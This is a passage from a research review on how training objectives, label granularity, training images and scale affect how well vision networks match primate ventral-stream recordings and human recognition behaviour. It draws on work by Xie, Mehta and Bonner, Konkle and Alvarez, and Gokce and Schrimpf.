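| Training of ResNet-50 | Neural mean | IT | Behaviour (i2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.107 |
| Position | 0.405 | 0.480 | 0.072 |
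| Rotation | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Category, rendered images | 0.412 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| Category, ImageNet photographs | 0.430 | 0.557 | 0.416 |

An untrained network already predicts IT to some extent, because a linear map can make use of even random features. A fairer way to compare objectives is to ask how much of the improvement from category training a spatial task also delivers. For distance and the neural mean, that share is

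(0.399 − 0.238) / (0.412 − 0.238) = 0.161 / 0.174 ≈ 93%

The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Share of the category network's gain | Neural mean | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93% | 89% | 21% |
| Position | 96% | 92% | 12% |
| Rotation | 95% | 84% | 36% |

The network trained only to judge distance achieved nine tenths of the gain in neural alignment but a fifth of the gain in behavioural alignment. This dissociation is especially clear because the architecture and images were the same across training tasks.

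Category training beats distance training by 0.029 in IT but by only 0.013 in the neural mean, so the difference must be smaller in the earlier areas. That makes sense if early visual features are useful for almost any task. The neural mean therefore understates the effect of the objective in IT, where most researchers would expect to find it.

IT scores had room to rise, since the ImageNet network beat the rendered-category network by 0.056, about twice the difference between category and distance training. It did so even though the IT benchmark's pictures, which show three-dimensional objects pasted onto backgrounds, look more like the rendered images than like photographs. The two networks were trained on different images and different numbers of categories, so it is unclear which difference helped. But at least one of them seems to matter more for predicting IT than whether a network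 is trained on category or distance. The ImageNet network scored slightly lower than the rendered-category network on behaviour, so its advantage in IT did not extend to recognition errors.

### Scores during training

Xie and colleagues also followed the networks through training and correlated performance on the trained task with each kind of alignment.

| Trained task | Correlation with neural alignment | Correlation with behavioural alignment |
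|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.975 | −0.273 |
| Position | 0.941 | −0.073 |
| Rotation | 0.736 | 0.744 |
| Category | 0.958 | 0.982 |

The neural column weakens an argument that had favoured object recognition since 2014. Yamins and colleagues found that networks that categorised better also predicted IT better, and many researchers took this as a sign that IT is optimised for recognition. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.975 would suggest that the ventral stream is optimised for judging distance. Xie told Trafton that what the ventral stream is optimised for remains an open question, since either kind of training produces a network that resembles it by current measures.

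These correlations don't show that accuracy on the task causes neural alignment. Any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate strongly, and successive snapshots of one network are not independent observations. The contrast between the two columns is more informative, because both come from the same networks at the same stages. As the distance network improved at its task, its neural alignment rose but its behavioural alignment did not. Its final behavioural score was still above the untrained level, so the small gain probably came early in training.

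### Why rotation differs from distance and position

Rotation is the only spatial task for which behavioural alignment rose with performance. A likely reason is that an angle of rotation has meaning only relative to a canonical pose, which depends on what the object is. Zero rotation might mean base down with the spout to the right for a kettle, and lying flat with the display at the top for a calculator. A network can locate either object without distinguishing it from its background in any detail, but it needs some information about what the object is to determine how far the object has been turned.

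Work on other networks fits this explanation. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, rendered 20 objects from 50 viewpoints each and tried to read the viewpoint from the features of networks trained on ImageNet. A linear readout worked for most networks when it was fitted on other views of the same objects. When they left one object out of the fitting, it failed for every network they tried. The viewpoint information in these networks was therefore specific to each object, as one would expect if pose and identity are hard to separate.

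Recognising an object can help a network judge its distance, since a nearby calculator and a distant sofa can take up the same area of an image. The distance network did score a little higher on behaviour than the position network (0.107 against 0.072). But apparent size alone gives a rough estimate of distance if the objects do not differ too much in physical size, and the negative correlation during training suggests that further progress on distance came from something other than better recognition.

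Even for rotation, the behavioural gain was modest. The correlation of 0.744 shows that the score tended to rise as the task improved, but not how far it rose. The rotation network ended at 0.171, well under half the category network's score. Judging an object's rough orientation evidently requires much less than telling a dog from a bear the way people do.

### The two scores come from different layers

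Xie and colleagues compared the networks with one another to find out why such different tasks gave similar neural scores. The networks were almost indistinguishable by CKA in their early and middle layers and diverged only in the last ones, where each had to produce a different kind of answer.

This matters because the neural and behavioural scores use different layers. In these networks, the layers chosen to stand for brain areas mostly came before the point of divergence, whereas the penultimate layer, which supplies the behavioural score, comes after it. The dissociation could therefore arise in three steps:

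1. The distance and category networks learn much the same features in their early and middle layers.
2. The neural score compares those shared features with the neurons, so the two networks get similar results.
3. The last layers adapt the features to distance or to category, and the behavioural score reflects only the adapted version.

This adaptation may involve changing how the network represents location. A ResNet's penultimate layer averages each feature over the whole image, which discards the feature's location. A network trained on position must therefore use the last layers before the average to convert location into separate features, such as one that is active when the object is on the left. A network trained on category doesn't need this conversion and can use those layers to separate kettles from calculators.

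On this account, the neural comparison comes close to scoring one representation twice, so the tie is not evidence that two very different representations can both resemble IT. The result still counts against the view that only a recognition objective can produce that representation, but the comparison largely leaves out the parts of the networks that differ most.

It also raises a question about which layers belong in the model. Researchers record neurons in IT, and IT activity also seems to support recognition. If a middle layer of the network stands for IT and a later layer produces the behaviour, the model implies that a good deal of processing happens between IT and the choice. A direct test would train the 24-object classifier on the layer that stands for IT. If the distance network then made errors as human-like as the category network's, the dissociation would lie entirely in the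 last layers. If its score stayed low, the linear map to neurons would be missing something in the middle layers that matters for recognition. That is possible even when CKA is high, because the differences that matter for recognising an object may be too small to affect CKA much.

### Variation in properties outside the task

It is not obvious why the early and middle layers are similar, since the distance loss does not reward a network for representing rotation or category. Xie and colleagues considered two possibilities. A network might learn to ignore the properties it does not have to report, which would make networks trained on different tasks less alike as those properties varied more. Or it might learn to represent them because they help with its own task, which would make the networks more alike.

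A simple case shows how an unreported property can help. Suppose the object is a flat plate of width W at distance d, turned by an angle θ away from facing the camera. Its width in the image is roughly

w = f W cos θ / d

where f is a constant of the camera. Solving for distance gives d = f W cos θ / w. A plate 40 centimetres wide that faces the camera from 4 metres away looks just as wide as the same plate at 2 metres turned by 60°. If every training image showed the same plate facing the camera, the network could estimate distance from the image width alone. If the plates also differ in rotation and size, it has to take account of both, even though the loss only ever mentions distance. The colour of the light would still be irrelevant, and the network could safely ignore it.

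To decide between the two possibilities, Xie and colleagues varied how much the properties outside the task differed between images. With more variation, networks became more similar to those trained on other tasks and learned more about the properties they did not have to report. The researchers conclude that this variation explains part of the convergence. Their result agrees with the finding that the networks that best match primates tend to keep pose separate from identity instead of discarding it.

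The effect also limits what one can conclude about objectives. The distance network saw 548 objects in many positions and poses, and that variety contributed to results that one might otherwise credit to the objective. A distance network trained on one plate that always faced the camera might predict IT badly. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that several objectives lead to similar early and middle layers when the images are varied enough. This condition is easy to overlook because most photograph collections also vary in pose, size and position.

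### Position, pose and distance in IT

Recordings had shown years earlier that IT carries much more than object identity, which makes it less surprising that spatial training produces a good model of it. In 2016, Hong, Yamins and colleagues reported on neurons in V4 and IT of macaques that viewed objects from eight categories at many positions, sizes and poses on natural backgrounds. They used linear readouts to estimate each of these properties from the activity of each area. IT gave better estimates than V4 for every property they measured, including position, which neuroscientists had often considered a low-level feature. IT activity was also better than V4 activity at predicting which tasks people found easy or hard.

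In the same work, Hong and colleagues did the reverse of Xie's experiment by trying to read spatial properties from a network trained only to categorise. The top hidden layer gave the best results on every task, including the spatial ones, and results improved from lower to higher layers as they do from lower to higher visual areas. Category training thus preserved spatial information up to the top of the network, whereas Xie's distance and position networks seem to have kept little of the information needed for human-like recognition at theirs. The comparison is loose, because Hong measured how well a property could be recovered and Xie measured the pattern of errors. Still, it suggests that training on categories preserves spatial information more readily than spatial training preserves what recognition requires.

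Later studies have also examined distance from the viewer. In *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex*, Gunay (2025) used 465 photographs of single objects to test whether depth could be read from IT activity and from networks that model it. *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, an abstract on the same photographs, reports that depth estimates from the network VGG-16 correlated with the true values at 0.77. The relation remained after controlling for object size, so the network's features contained other cues to depth.

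Position also seems to be factorised from other properties as early as V4. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* tested this with naturalistic images and found that an object's position and several irrelevant features changed activity in separate directions.

The evidence on rotation is less favourable to a spatial account. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested IT for equivariance, meaning that neural activity changes in a regular, predictable way as an object turns. A brain area with this property could support judgements about unseen views. They recorded from 29 neurons in one monkey and searched for three dimensions of activity that rotated as the camera moved around the object. They found more regularity than expected by chance, but no more than in a late layer of AlexNet and less than in AlexNet's early layers or the raw pixels. This does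 not contradict Hong and colleagues, because activity can contain information about pose without changing in a regular way. It suggests that IT is not organised mainly to represent rotation, though 29 neurons from one animal are not enough to be conclusive.

Some proposals go beyond a choice between category and a few spatial latents. Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue, in *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex implements inverse graphics*, that body-responsive areas of IT infer from an image the kind of scene description a graphics program would start from. Such a description would include both shape and pose, so it could support both recognition and spatial judgement. Training on distance alone or category alone would then each capture part of the objective.

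### A recognition test for networks that did not learn recognition

The behavioural benchmark is a categorisation task. The category network was trained on a very similar task with 1.3 million images, while the distance network was not. Part of the gap between 0.440 and 0.107 may therefore show only that networks do better on tasks they were trained for. Poor recognition can also make it hard for a network to score well on i2n, because if its choices are close to guessing on most images, they contain little pattern to compare with people's choices.

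Xie and colleagues did not score any spatial behaviour. People and monkeys also make errors when they judge an object's distance or position, and a distance network might match those errors better than a category network does. If so, there would be a double dissociation, with each objective producing human-like behaviour on its own task while both produce similar neural scores. Without that test, the low behavioural scores show that spatial training is not enough for human-like recognition, but not that it fails to produce human-like behaviour in general. The necessary data may not be hard to get, since Hong and colleagues had already measured how well people judge spatial properties of objects in the kind of images that Brain-Score uses for IT.

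Recent work suggests that such a test might be hard for every network. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, compared where people perceive an object to be with the position encoded in macaque IT and in vision networks. The position encoded in IT shifts with perception, but the position encoded in the networks does not. Training a network on true coordinates, as Xie and colleagues did, would not obviously fix this, because it rewards the network for reporting where the object is rather than where people see it.

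Xie and colleagues also had their networks scored on five IT benchmarks whose data are not public. Category-trained networks scored higher on two, and spatially trained networks scored higher on one. This result is too close to rank the objectives, but it shows that the networks' scores can differ on some recordings even though they are similar on the public benchmark.

The method of comparison may also hide differences. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared standard vision networks with the ventral stream, a lateral pathway and the dorsal stream, which neuroscientists associate with spatial location. A linear readout predicted all three about equally well, with correlations of 0.180, 0.179 and 0.232. A stricter measure, sensitive to the particular axes along which activity varies, gave 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.047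 for the lateral and 0.058 for the dorsal. If a linear fit cannot distinguish a recognition pathway from a spatial one, it is not surprising that it barely distinguishes networks trained for recognition from networks trained on spatial tasks. In Trafton's article, Xie similarly said that the field needs better ways to compare models with the brain.

### Adding a spatial task to a general one

A different way to test the role of spatial objectives is to add one to a network that already learns something else. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) did this with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and trains a network to give similar activity to two altered copies of the same photograph. The added task cuts a photograph into quarters, shows the network two of them and asks in which of eight directions one lies from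 the other. The total loss is

L = L_contrastive + α · L_position

where α sets the weight of the spatial task. The researchers trained ResNet-18 with seven values of α and scored each version on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They did not measure behavioural alignment. Five of the seven versions show the pattern:

| α | Object classification | Relative position | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
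| 0 | 82.6% | 14.2% | 0.5236 | 0.4771 |
| 0.00002 | 85.6% | 35.6% | 0.5237 | 0.5027 |
| 0.0005 | 85.7% | 86.1% | 0.5312 | 0.5045 |
| 0.01 | 85.2% | 95.3% | 0.5413 | 0.4932 |
| 0.05 | 81.9% | 93.3% | 0.5371 | 0.4817 |

The paper concludes that predicting relative position makes a network more like the whole ventral stream. One objection is that the spatial task also improved object classification, which could have raised the neural scores on its own. The paper responds with the version at α = 0.05, which classified objects slightly worse than the original network but still had higher neural scores in all four areas. This is reasonably convincing for V4 but less so for IT, where the difference is only 0.0046 and the reported uncertainty of each score is nearly 0.003.

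The full results suggest a division between V4 and IT. Across the seven versions, V4 scores closely followed accuracy on relative position (rank correlation 0.96) and were unrelated to object classification (−0.07). IT scores tended to follow classification (0.71) and were unrelated to relative position (−0.11). Most of the improvement in IT was already present at the smallest weight, when the network still got the direction wrong almost two thirds of the time. Seven versions of one network are too few for firm conclusions, and the direction between two pieces of a photograph is not the same as an object's distance or pose. But here the spatial task seems to have raised IT scores mainly by improving the features for recognition, a less radical conclusion than Xie's.

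Recognition training may not need very detailed categories to produce neural alignment. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained on 2 to 64 broad classes can match or exceed the neural alignment of networks trained on 1,000 classes.

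## Controlled comparisons of other training objectives

Xie and colleagues trained networks on a different property of the object instead of its category. Other researchers stayed closer to category training but changed how many categories a network learns, whether it sees any labels, or how its loss penalises mistakes. Several of these changes have little effect on neural alignment but a clear effect on behavioural alignment. However, most of these studies measure behavioural alignment by perceived similarity, which could improve without the network making more human-like recognition errors.

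### Coarse labels from median splits

ImageNet's 1,000 categories separate many breeds of dog, and it is hard to see how an infant or a monkey would get such detailed supervision. Young children can tell animate from inanimate things well before they can identify particular kinds. Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University therefore tested how fine the labels need to be, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*.

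They derived their labels from existing networks. A source network turns every ImageNet photograph into a list of features, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which those features vary most. Dividing the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes. Dividing them at the median of the second component as well gives four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. The label of an image is

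y = 2ⁿ⁻¹b₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²b₂ + … + bₙ

where bⱼ is 1 if the image lies above the median on component j, and 0 otherwise. With three splits, a photograph above the median on the first and third components but not on the second gets the label 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, one of eight from 0 to 7. Each median is taken over all the photographs, so every split is even but the resulting classes are not. The eight classes derived from one source network contained between 94,073 and 221,129 photographs each.

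The main source networks were AlexNet and CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP's first component separates natural things from manufactured ones. Its second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, so the classes are not always ones a person would think of. Three splits convey at most 3 bits about an image, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 categories.

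Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes. Most had a design similar to AlexNet's, with five convolutional layers and two further layers before the output. The comparison network learned the original 1,000 categories from the same million photographs, so only the labels and the number of output units differed. They trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights.

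### Eight classes against 1,000

The researchers scored the networks by RSA on three sets of data, two neural and one behavioural.

| Data | Source | Items used for the final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT | 258 recording sites in two animals | 5,000 photographs of objects |
| Human ventral stream | functional MRI scans of eight people | 907 photographs of scenes |
| Perceived similarity | 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by about 12,000 people | 1,484 kinds of object |

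Each comparison used the network's best-matching layer, chosen on separate items, so the behavioural score may come from any layer, whereas i2n uses the penultimate one. The score measures how closely the network's similarities match those in a published model that summarises odd-one-out choices in 66 dimensions, not how well the network predicts individual choices.

On both neural datasets, networks trained on as few as eight classes scored at least as high as the network trained on 1,000. In early visual areas, training of any kind made little difference, and in macaque V1 the untrained network had the highest score.

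The behavioural difference was larger. On a subset of 380 kinds of object, similarities in a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes correlated with human similarities at 0.576, compared with 0.392 for the 1,000-class network. The coarse network was closer to people for 82% of all 1,854 kinds of object and, on average, in every broad group, including animals, food, tools and vehicles. Coarsely trained networks also scored higher than every large pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP. That ranking is only descriptive, because the pretrained networks differed in their data and training procedures and the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

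Whether this counts as a dissociation depends on the neural measure. By RSA, coarse labels raised both neural and behavioural alignment, though behavioural alignment rose more. Mehta and Bonner also fitted a linear map from network features to each voxel, the small block of tissue that an MRI scan measures. By that measure, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. Their behavioural alignment was still much higher, so the linear map does show a dissociation. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of network contain similar information, but broad distinctions account for more of the activity in the coarsely trained ones. RSA is sensitive to that difference, whereas a fitted map can adjust for it.

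### Which broad classes work

Training on coarse classes is not enough on its own to improve neural alignment. As a control, the researchers applied the same median splits to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs, which produced classes based on low-level features such as brightness. Networks trained on these classes had lower neural alignment than an untrained network.

The successful labels could have worked well because of the source network. A 3-bit label carries little information about an image, but the choice of which 3 bits to use can draw on everything the network learned. Mehta and Bonner addressed this with two sets of labels that did not depend on a pretrained vision network. For one set, they sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into eight classes by whether each was natural or manufactured, small or large, and usually found indoors or outdoors. A language model drafted this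 classification and the researchers corrected it. These classes gave results similar to those from the data-driven ones.

The other set came from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and gave weaker results. Alignment rose with the number of classes, exceeding that of the 1,000-class network from 10 classes upwards on perceived similarity but only at 57 classes on human brain scans. The researchers trained just one network for each number of classes, but the result suggests that eight classes are enough only if they are well chosen. The distinctions between natural and manufactured and between small and large also organise high-level visual cortex, so training a network on them gives it some of the structure it is then tested for.

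Other attempts to build a broad distinction into models have failed. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested models designed to include several properties of human vision, including sensitivity to the division between animals and other objects. None of the models captured brain representations well.

Simplifying a network trained on 1,000 classes does not reproduce the effect of coarse training. Mehta and Bonner reduced both kinds of network to their first few principal components. The coarse network was better aligned at three components and remained so as they added more. Alignment also did not follow accuracy on the training task. Networks trained on the same number of classes, but with labels from different sources, differed widely in accuracy and had similar alignment.

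The advantage on perceived similarity also held with much less training data. Networks trained on coarse labels for only ten photographs per ImageNet category (10,000 photographs, about 1% of the full set) matched human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. But if the coarse labels come from CLIP, the method still depends on a much larger dataset, because CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images.

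Three more recent designs gave the same result on perceived similarity: ResNet-50, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. The advantage was largest for ConvNeXt and the transformer. The researchers scored the transformer after 20 of 90 planned training passes, when the 1,000-class version correctly named 67% of held-out photographs. A fine-grained task may take longer to learn, so full training could narrow the gap.

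### Perceived similarity and recognition errors

These behavioural results can't be compared directly with the i2n scores of Xie's networks. The two measures use different parts of a network's response. The activity that image i of object c produces can be written as

a(c, i) = ā(c) + δ(c, i)

where ā(c) is the average over all images of that object and δ(c, i) is the image's deviation from the average. Mehta and Bonner averaged the activity over about 14 photographs of each kind of object before computing similarities, so their score depends only on ā, whereas i2n removes object-level averages and depends on how individual images deviate.

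Coarse training rewards a network for getting some of the averages right. If dogs and bears share a label, the loss falls when the network gives them similar activity and separates both from kettles. People also judge dogs and bears to be more similar to each other than to kettles. The loss never penalises the network for confusing a dog with a bear, but in i2n the bear may be the distractor that the network has to tell from the dog.

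A model can get a high similarity score by capturing only broad distinctions. For example, people might rate the dissimilarity of every pair drawn from 20 animals and 20 vehicles, with ratings averaging 0.5 for pairs of the same type and 0.9 for mixed pairs, and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average. Of the 780 pairs, 400 are mixed, so the animal–vehicle division accounts for 0.040 of a total variance of 0.050. A model that represents only this division, with no differences among animals or among vehicles, would have a correlation of √(0.040 / 0.050) ≈ 0.89 with people's ratings.

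Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, used a stricter test to tell coarse agreement from fine. Unlike ordinary RSA, their method withholds the names of the objects and looks for the matching that makes the human and model tables of dissimilarities agree best. It minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

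over all i, j, k and l. Here D is the human table, D′ is the model's, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which human object i is matched to model object k. The score is the share of objects matched to themselves. If a model represents only broad categories, the method will match a dog to some animal, but rarely to the dog.

Networks trained like CLIP on images and text had the highest rate of exact matches, at 20%. Networks trained on images without labels matched objects to the right broad category more often than chance, but did no better than chance at exact matches. Takahashi and colleagues did not include networks trained on a few coarse labels. If broad categories explain the high RSA scores of such networks, the networks should do much better on category matches than on exact ones.

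Coarse training would not necessarily lower i2n, because the classifier added for that score can use any feature in the penultimate layer, and networks often retain information that their training task does not require. In Xie's experiment, training on 117 categories gave slightly better i2n scores than training on ImageNet's 1,000, though the images differed too. But eight classes may be too few. Mehta and Bonner did not measure recognition errors, and they accept that recognising many specific categories, as people can, requires more than a handful of broad distinctions. They suggest that coarse learning could come first, with finer learning then adding detail within each class.

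### Training without labels

Researchers tried removing labels altogether before they tried making them coarser. If a network trained without labels can predict the ventral stream as well as one trained to categorise, category supervision is not essential. In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues tested this with recordings from macaques and found that contrastive networks predicted neurons in V1, V4 and IT as well as category-trained networks did. Networks trained on other objectives that did not use category labels did worse, including those that reconstructed their input, predicted the next frame of a video, added colour to grey images or estimated depth.

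The depth result seems to conflict with Xie's finding that distance training almost matches category training. But the two tasks may require different features, since Xie's network output a single distance for a single object. The variety of objects, poses and backgrounds in Xie's rendered images may also have mattered. Conclusions about depth training therefore depend on what the network must output and on the images used.

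In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) made a closely controlled comparison of two networks as models of the human brain. Both networks had the same AlexNet-based design and saw the same photographs. One learned the photographs' categories. The other was a contrastive network that took five altered copies of each photograph, which differed in cropping, scale and colour. Training moved the representations of the five copies towards their average and away from those of the 4,096 most recently seen images.

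The researchers compared both networks with brain scans of people viewing two sets of pictures: eight items in five orientations each, and 72 inanimate objects. They modelled each voxel's response as a weighted combination of network units, predicted the responses to new pictures, and compared the predicted similarities with the measured ones. The table gives the share of explainable variance that each network captured. The anterior occipito-temporal region is the last of the three regions along the ventral stream.

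| Brain region | Eight items: contrastive | Eight items: category | 72 objects: contrastive | 72 objects: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Posterior occipito-temporal | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Anterior occipito-temporal | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the category network was never significantly better at predicting the scans, although it was much better at categorisation. When each photograph was classified by its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, the category network was right 58.8% of the time and the contrastive networks 37.3%. Newer contrastive networks closed most of that gap but were no better at predicting the scans of the 72 objects. With RSA and no fitted weights, the two objectives were again about equal, except that the category network was better in the anterior region for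 the eight rotated items.

This parity weakens the argument that a brain-like representation requires category labels, but it does not show that the brain learns contrastively. Both networks left about 70% of the explainable variance in the anterior region unexplained on the 72 objects, so they may match only on the part that is easy to predict. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found evidence that the same few features make networks trained on different tasks similar to the brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to human brain scans. If most reasonable objectives produce those dimensions, it will be hard to distinguish the objectives by comparing neural scores.

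Later work extended the case for label-free training to brain regions that respond mainly to one category, such as faces or scenes. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that contrastive networks develop units with similar preferences, although they are trained without category labels. Disabling different groups of these units impaired different abilities. The face-preferring units also predicted responses in face-selective brain regions better than a network trained only on faces did.

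In the comparison by Takahashi and colleagues, networks trained with labels or captions matched people's broad categories better than networks trained on images alone. Konkle and Alvarez, however, found that networks trained without labels matched neural responses about as well as networks trained with them. Together, these results suggest another dissociation, in which training without labels reduces alignment with perceived similarity more than it reduces neural alignment. This evidence is weaker than a single experiment with both measures would be, because it comes from different networks scored in different ways.

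### Scene tasks and the variety of training images

The Taskonomy collection covers a wider range of objectives. Its 26 networks, based on ResNet-50, were trained on the same 4 million images of indoor scenes, but for different tasks. These include naming objects, naming the type of room, estimating depth, finding the orientation of surfaces and reproducing the input. *Only Brains Align with Brains* scored the networks on its scans of ten people watching three-second videos. The figures below show how much of the variance in brain activity a linear map predicted for new videos, without correction for noise. PIT is a posterior part of inferotemporal cortex. The last row is a ResNet-50 trained to name ImageNet photographs.

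| Training | V1 | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes: object category | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Indoor scenes: scene category | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Indoor scenes: depth | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Indoor scenes: surface orientation | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Indoor scenes: reproducing the input | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet: object category | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Within the collection, the training objective clearly affects the scores. Object naming scores highest, the three-dimensional tasks reach about two thirds to three quarters of its score in PIT, and reproducing the input predicts almost nothing. Mahner and colleagues found the same order for universality in their ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks. Relative to object naming, depth scores lower here than distance did in Xie's experiment, but it scores far higher than the simplest two-dimensional task.

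The training images seem to matter even more. For a network that names objects, replacing indoor scenes with ImageNet photographs more than doubles the score in PIT, a much larger change than switching the task from depth to object naming produces. The labels and training details also changed, so the images may not explain the whole difference. But every network in the collection, whatever its task, scored below the other models in the study. Comparing a depth network from this collection with an ordinary ImageNet network would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the objective.

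Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, made controlled comparisons within a set of 224 models to separate such factors. According to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, very different architectures reached similar neural alignment, and the variety of training images influenced it most consistently. This seems to conflict with another result from Konkle and Alvarez, who trained their contrastive network on several image collections and found that the choice made little difference. However, most of their collections covered many objects or places. The one clear exception was a collection of only faces, which lowered the match in the two later regions for the eight rotated items. Variety may matter mainly when there is little of it, as in a collection of faces or indoor scenes.

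These neural comparisons show that the training objective can affect neural alignment when the images are held fixed. They do not show whether behavioural alignment would change too, because none of them measured recognition errors on the same networks. The Taskonomy networks would suit an i2n test of behavioural alignment, because they were trained on the same images with objectives ranging from object naming to depth estimation.

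### Loss functions and odd-one-out choices

The training objective clearly affects how well a network matches human judgments of similarity, even when network size does not. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of networks on the odd-one-out task, where the highest achievable score was 67.22%. A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099), and neither did its number of parameters.

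More controlled comparisons suggested that the loss function helps explain how well networks agree with people. ResNet-50 networks trained with different loss functions differed substantially in this agreement. Networks with different architectures but the same loss had similar scores, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied considerably. Agreement was also generally higher for networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more diverse sets of labelled images. Results were broadly the same for two other sets of human similarity judgements, from a task in which people arranged images on a screen.

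Agreement with people also depended on which label-free objective a network was trained on. Two contrastive networks agreed with people more than three related networks that learned from altered copies of the same image without contrasting them with other images, even though those three were more accurate on ImageNet. The label-free networks that agreed least were two trained on spatial tasks, one to work out the arrangement of a photograph's shuffled pieces and the other to tell how far a photograph had been rotated. Both also classified ImageNet images poorly. Their low scores are consistent with the weak behavioural alignment of Xie's spatially trained networks, though the measure of behaviour was different.

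Muttenthaler and colleagues then asked how much of the disagreement came from the way a network weights its features. They fitted a linear transformation to some of the human choices and tested it on images of other objects. Agreement improved substantially, and the differences between loss functions shrank. The objective therefore affects agreement partly through which features dominate the representation, rather than which features it contains. The networks trained on the largest datasets reached 60% to 61.5% after the transformation. Results varied little across their training sets, which ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close the remaining gap.

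This helps explain why a change of objective can affect perceived similarity but not neural predictivity, which includes a fitted linear map. It does not explain the distance network's low i2n score, because that score includes a fitted classifier.

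## What scaling experiments show

The experiments described so far mostly kept a network's size fixed and changed what it learned to do. Gokce and Schrimpf instead kept the task fixed, naming the object in a photograph, and varied the network's size, its architecture and the number of training photographs. As the networks and training sets grew, behavioural alignment kept rising while neural alignment levelled off. The two scores can therefore diverge even when the training objective stays the same.

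### Over 600 networks trained from scratch

Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks instead of comparing already trained ones. They used six families of architecture: AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, vision transformers and CORnet-S, a small network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it. They also built 33 variants of ResNet-18, changing the width of some to between a sixteenth and four times the usual, and the number of layers in others. They trained the networks on photographs from ImageNet or from EcoSet, which has over 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Some networks were trained on a whole dataset and others on only 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 photographs per category.

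*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that the networks in the earlier study had between about 150,000 and 304 million parameters, and that their training sets ranged from 565 images to 1.4 million.

The researchers scored every network on Brain-Score's public benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour (i2n). For each architecture, they used the version trained on all the images to choose which layer would represent each brain area, and kept that choice for versions trained on fewer images. Poorly trained networks may score slightly lower as a result if a different layer would have matched better. That could make the neural curve look steeper at the start, but it would not create a plateau at the end.

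### The two curves

To describe the trend, Gokce and Schrimpf worked with misalignment, L = 1 − S, where S is the alignment score as a share of the highest possible. They fitted a power law:

L = E + A · C^−α

C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the misalignment that would remain however much computation one added, A sets the size of the part that training can remove, and α sets how quickly it disappears. With C in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

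behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^−0.06

neural: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^−0.16

Using ten times more compute closes about 31% of the remaining gap between neural alignment and its limit of 0.48, but only 13% of the gap between behavioural alignment and its limit of 1. Neural alignment therefore approaches its limit faster, but that limit is lower.

| C | Behaviour | Neural | Within the tested range? |
|---|---|---|---|
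| 10⁴ | 0.19 | 0.35 | yes |
| 10⁶ | 0.39 | 0.42 | yes |
| 10⁸ | 0.54 | 0.45 | no |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.65 | 0.47 | no |

The tested range ends at roughly 10⁷ units. For the most demanding network, a forward pass over the training images takes 1.73 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass, and most networks went through their images 100 times. That comes to about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 5 million units, and perhaps several times more for architectures with longer training schedules.

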